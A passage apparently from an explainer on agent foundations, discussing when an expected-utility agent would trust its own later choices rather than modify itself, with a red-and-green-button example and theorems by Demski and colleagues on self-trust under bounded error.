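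A more realistic agent makes each choice separately and may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It could then press red both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to change itself.

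Demski and colleagues can prove that this agent won't prefer to modify itself if they assume it never faces such traps. They call that assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it nearly amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then try to derive trust from more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons about its choices. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which builds on their work, the resulting theorem requires the agent to be logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it believes.

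Real agents make errors, so the follow-up allows for them. Suppose the agent's only error is in estimating how much it will gain from its own later choice, and that this error is at most ε. Then modifying itself can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. Under further assumptions about how the agent learns, the follow-up argues that such errors shrink to zero on average over time. The agent might still make a bad edit early on, before it has learned enough to trust itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* lowers the standard in another way, by proposing that an agent trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period.

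Demski and colleagues consider only agents that maximise the expected value of a single utility function. Their theorems explain why such an agent might choose not to modify itself, but they don't cover the diner while her preferences are still cyclic, because she has no utility function by which to judge the person she will become.
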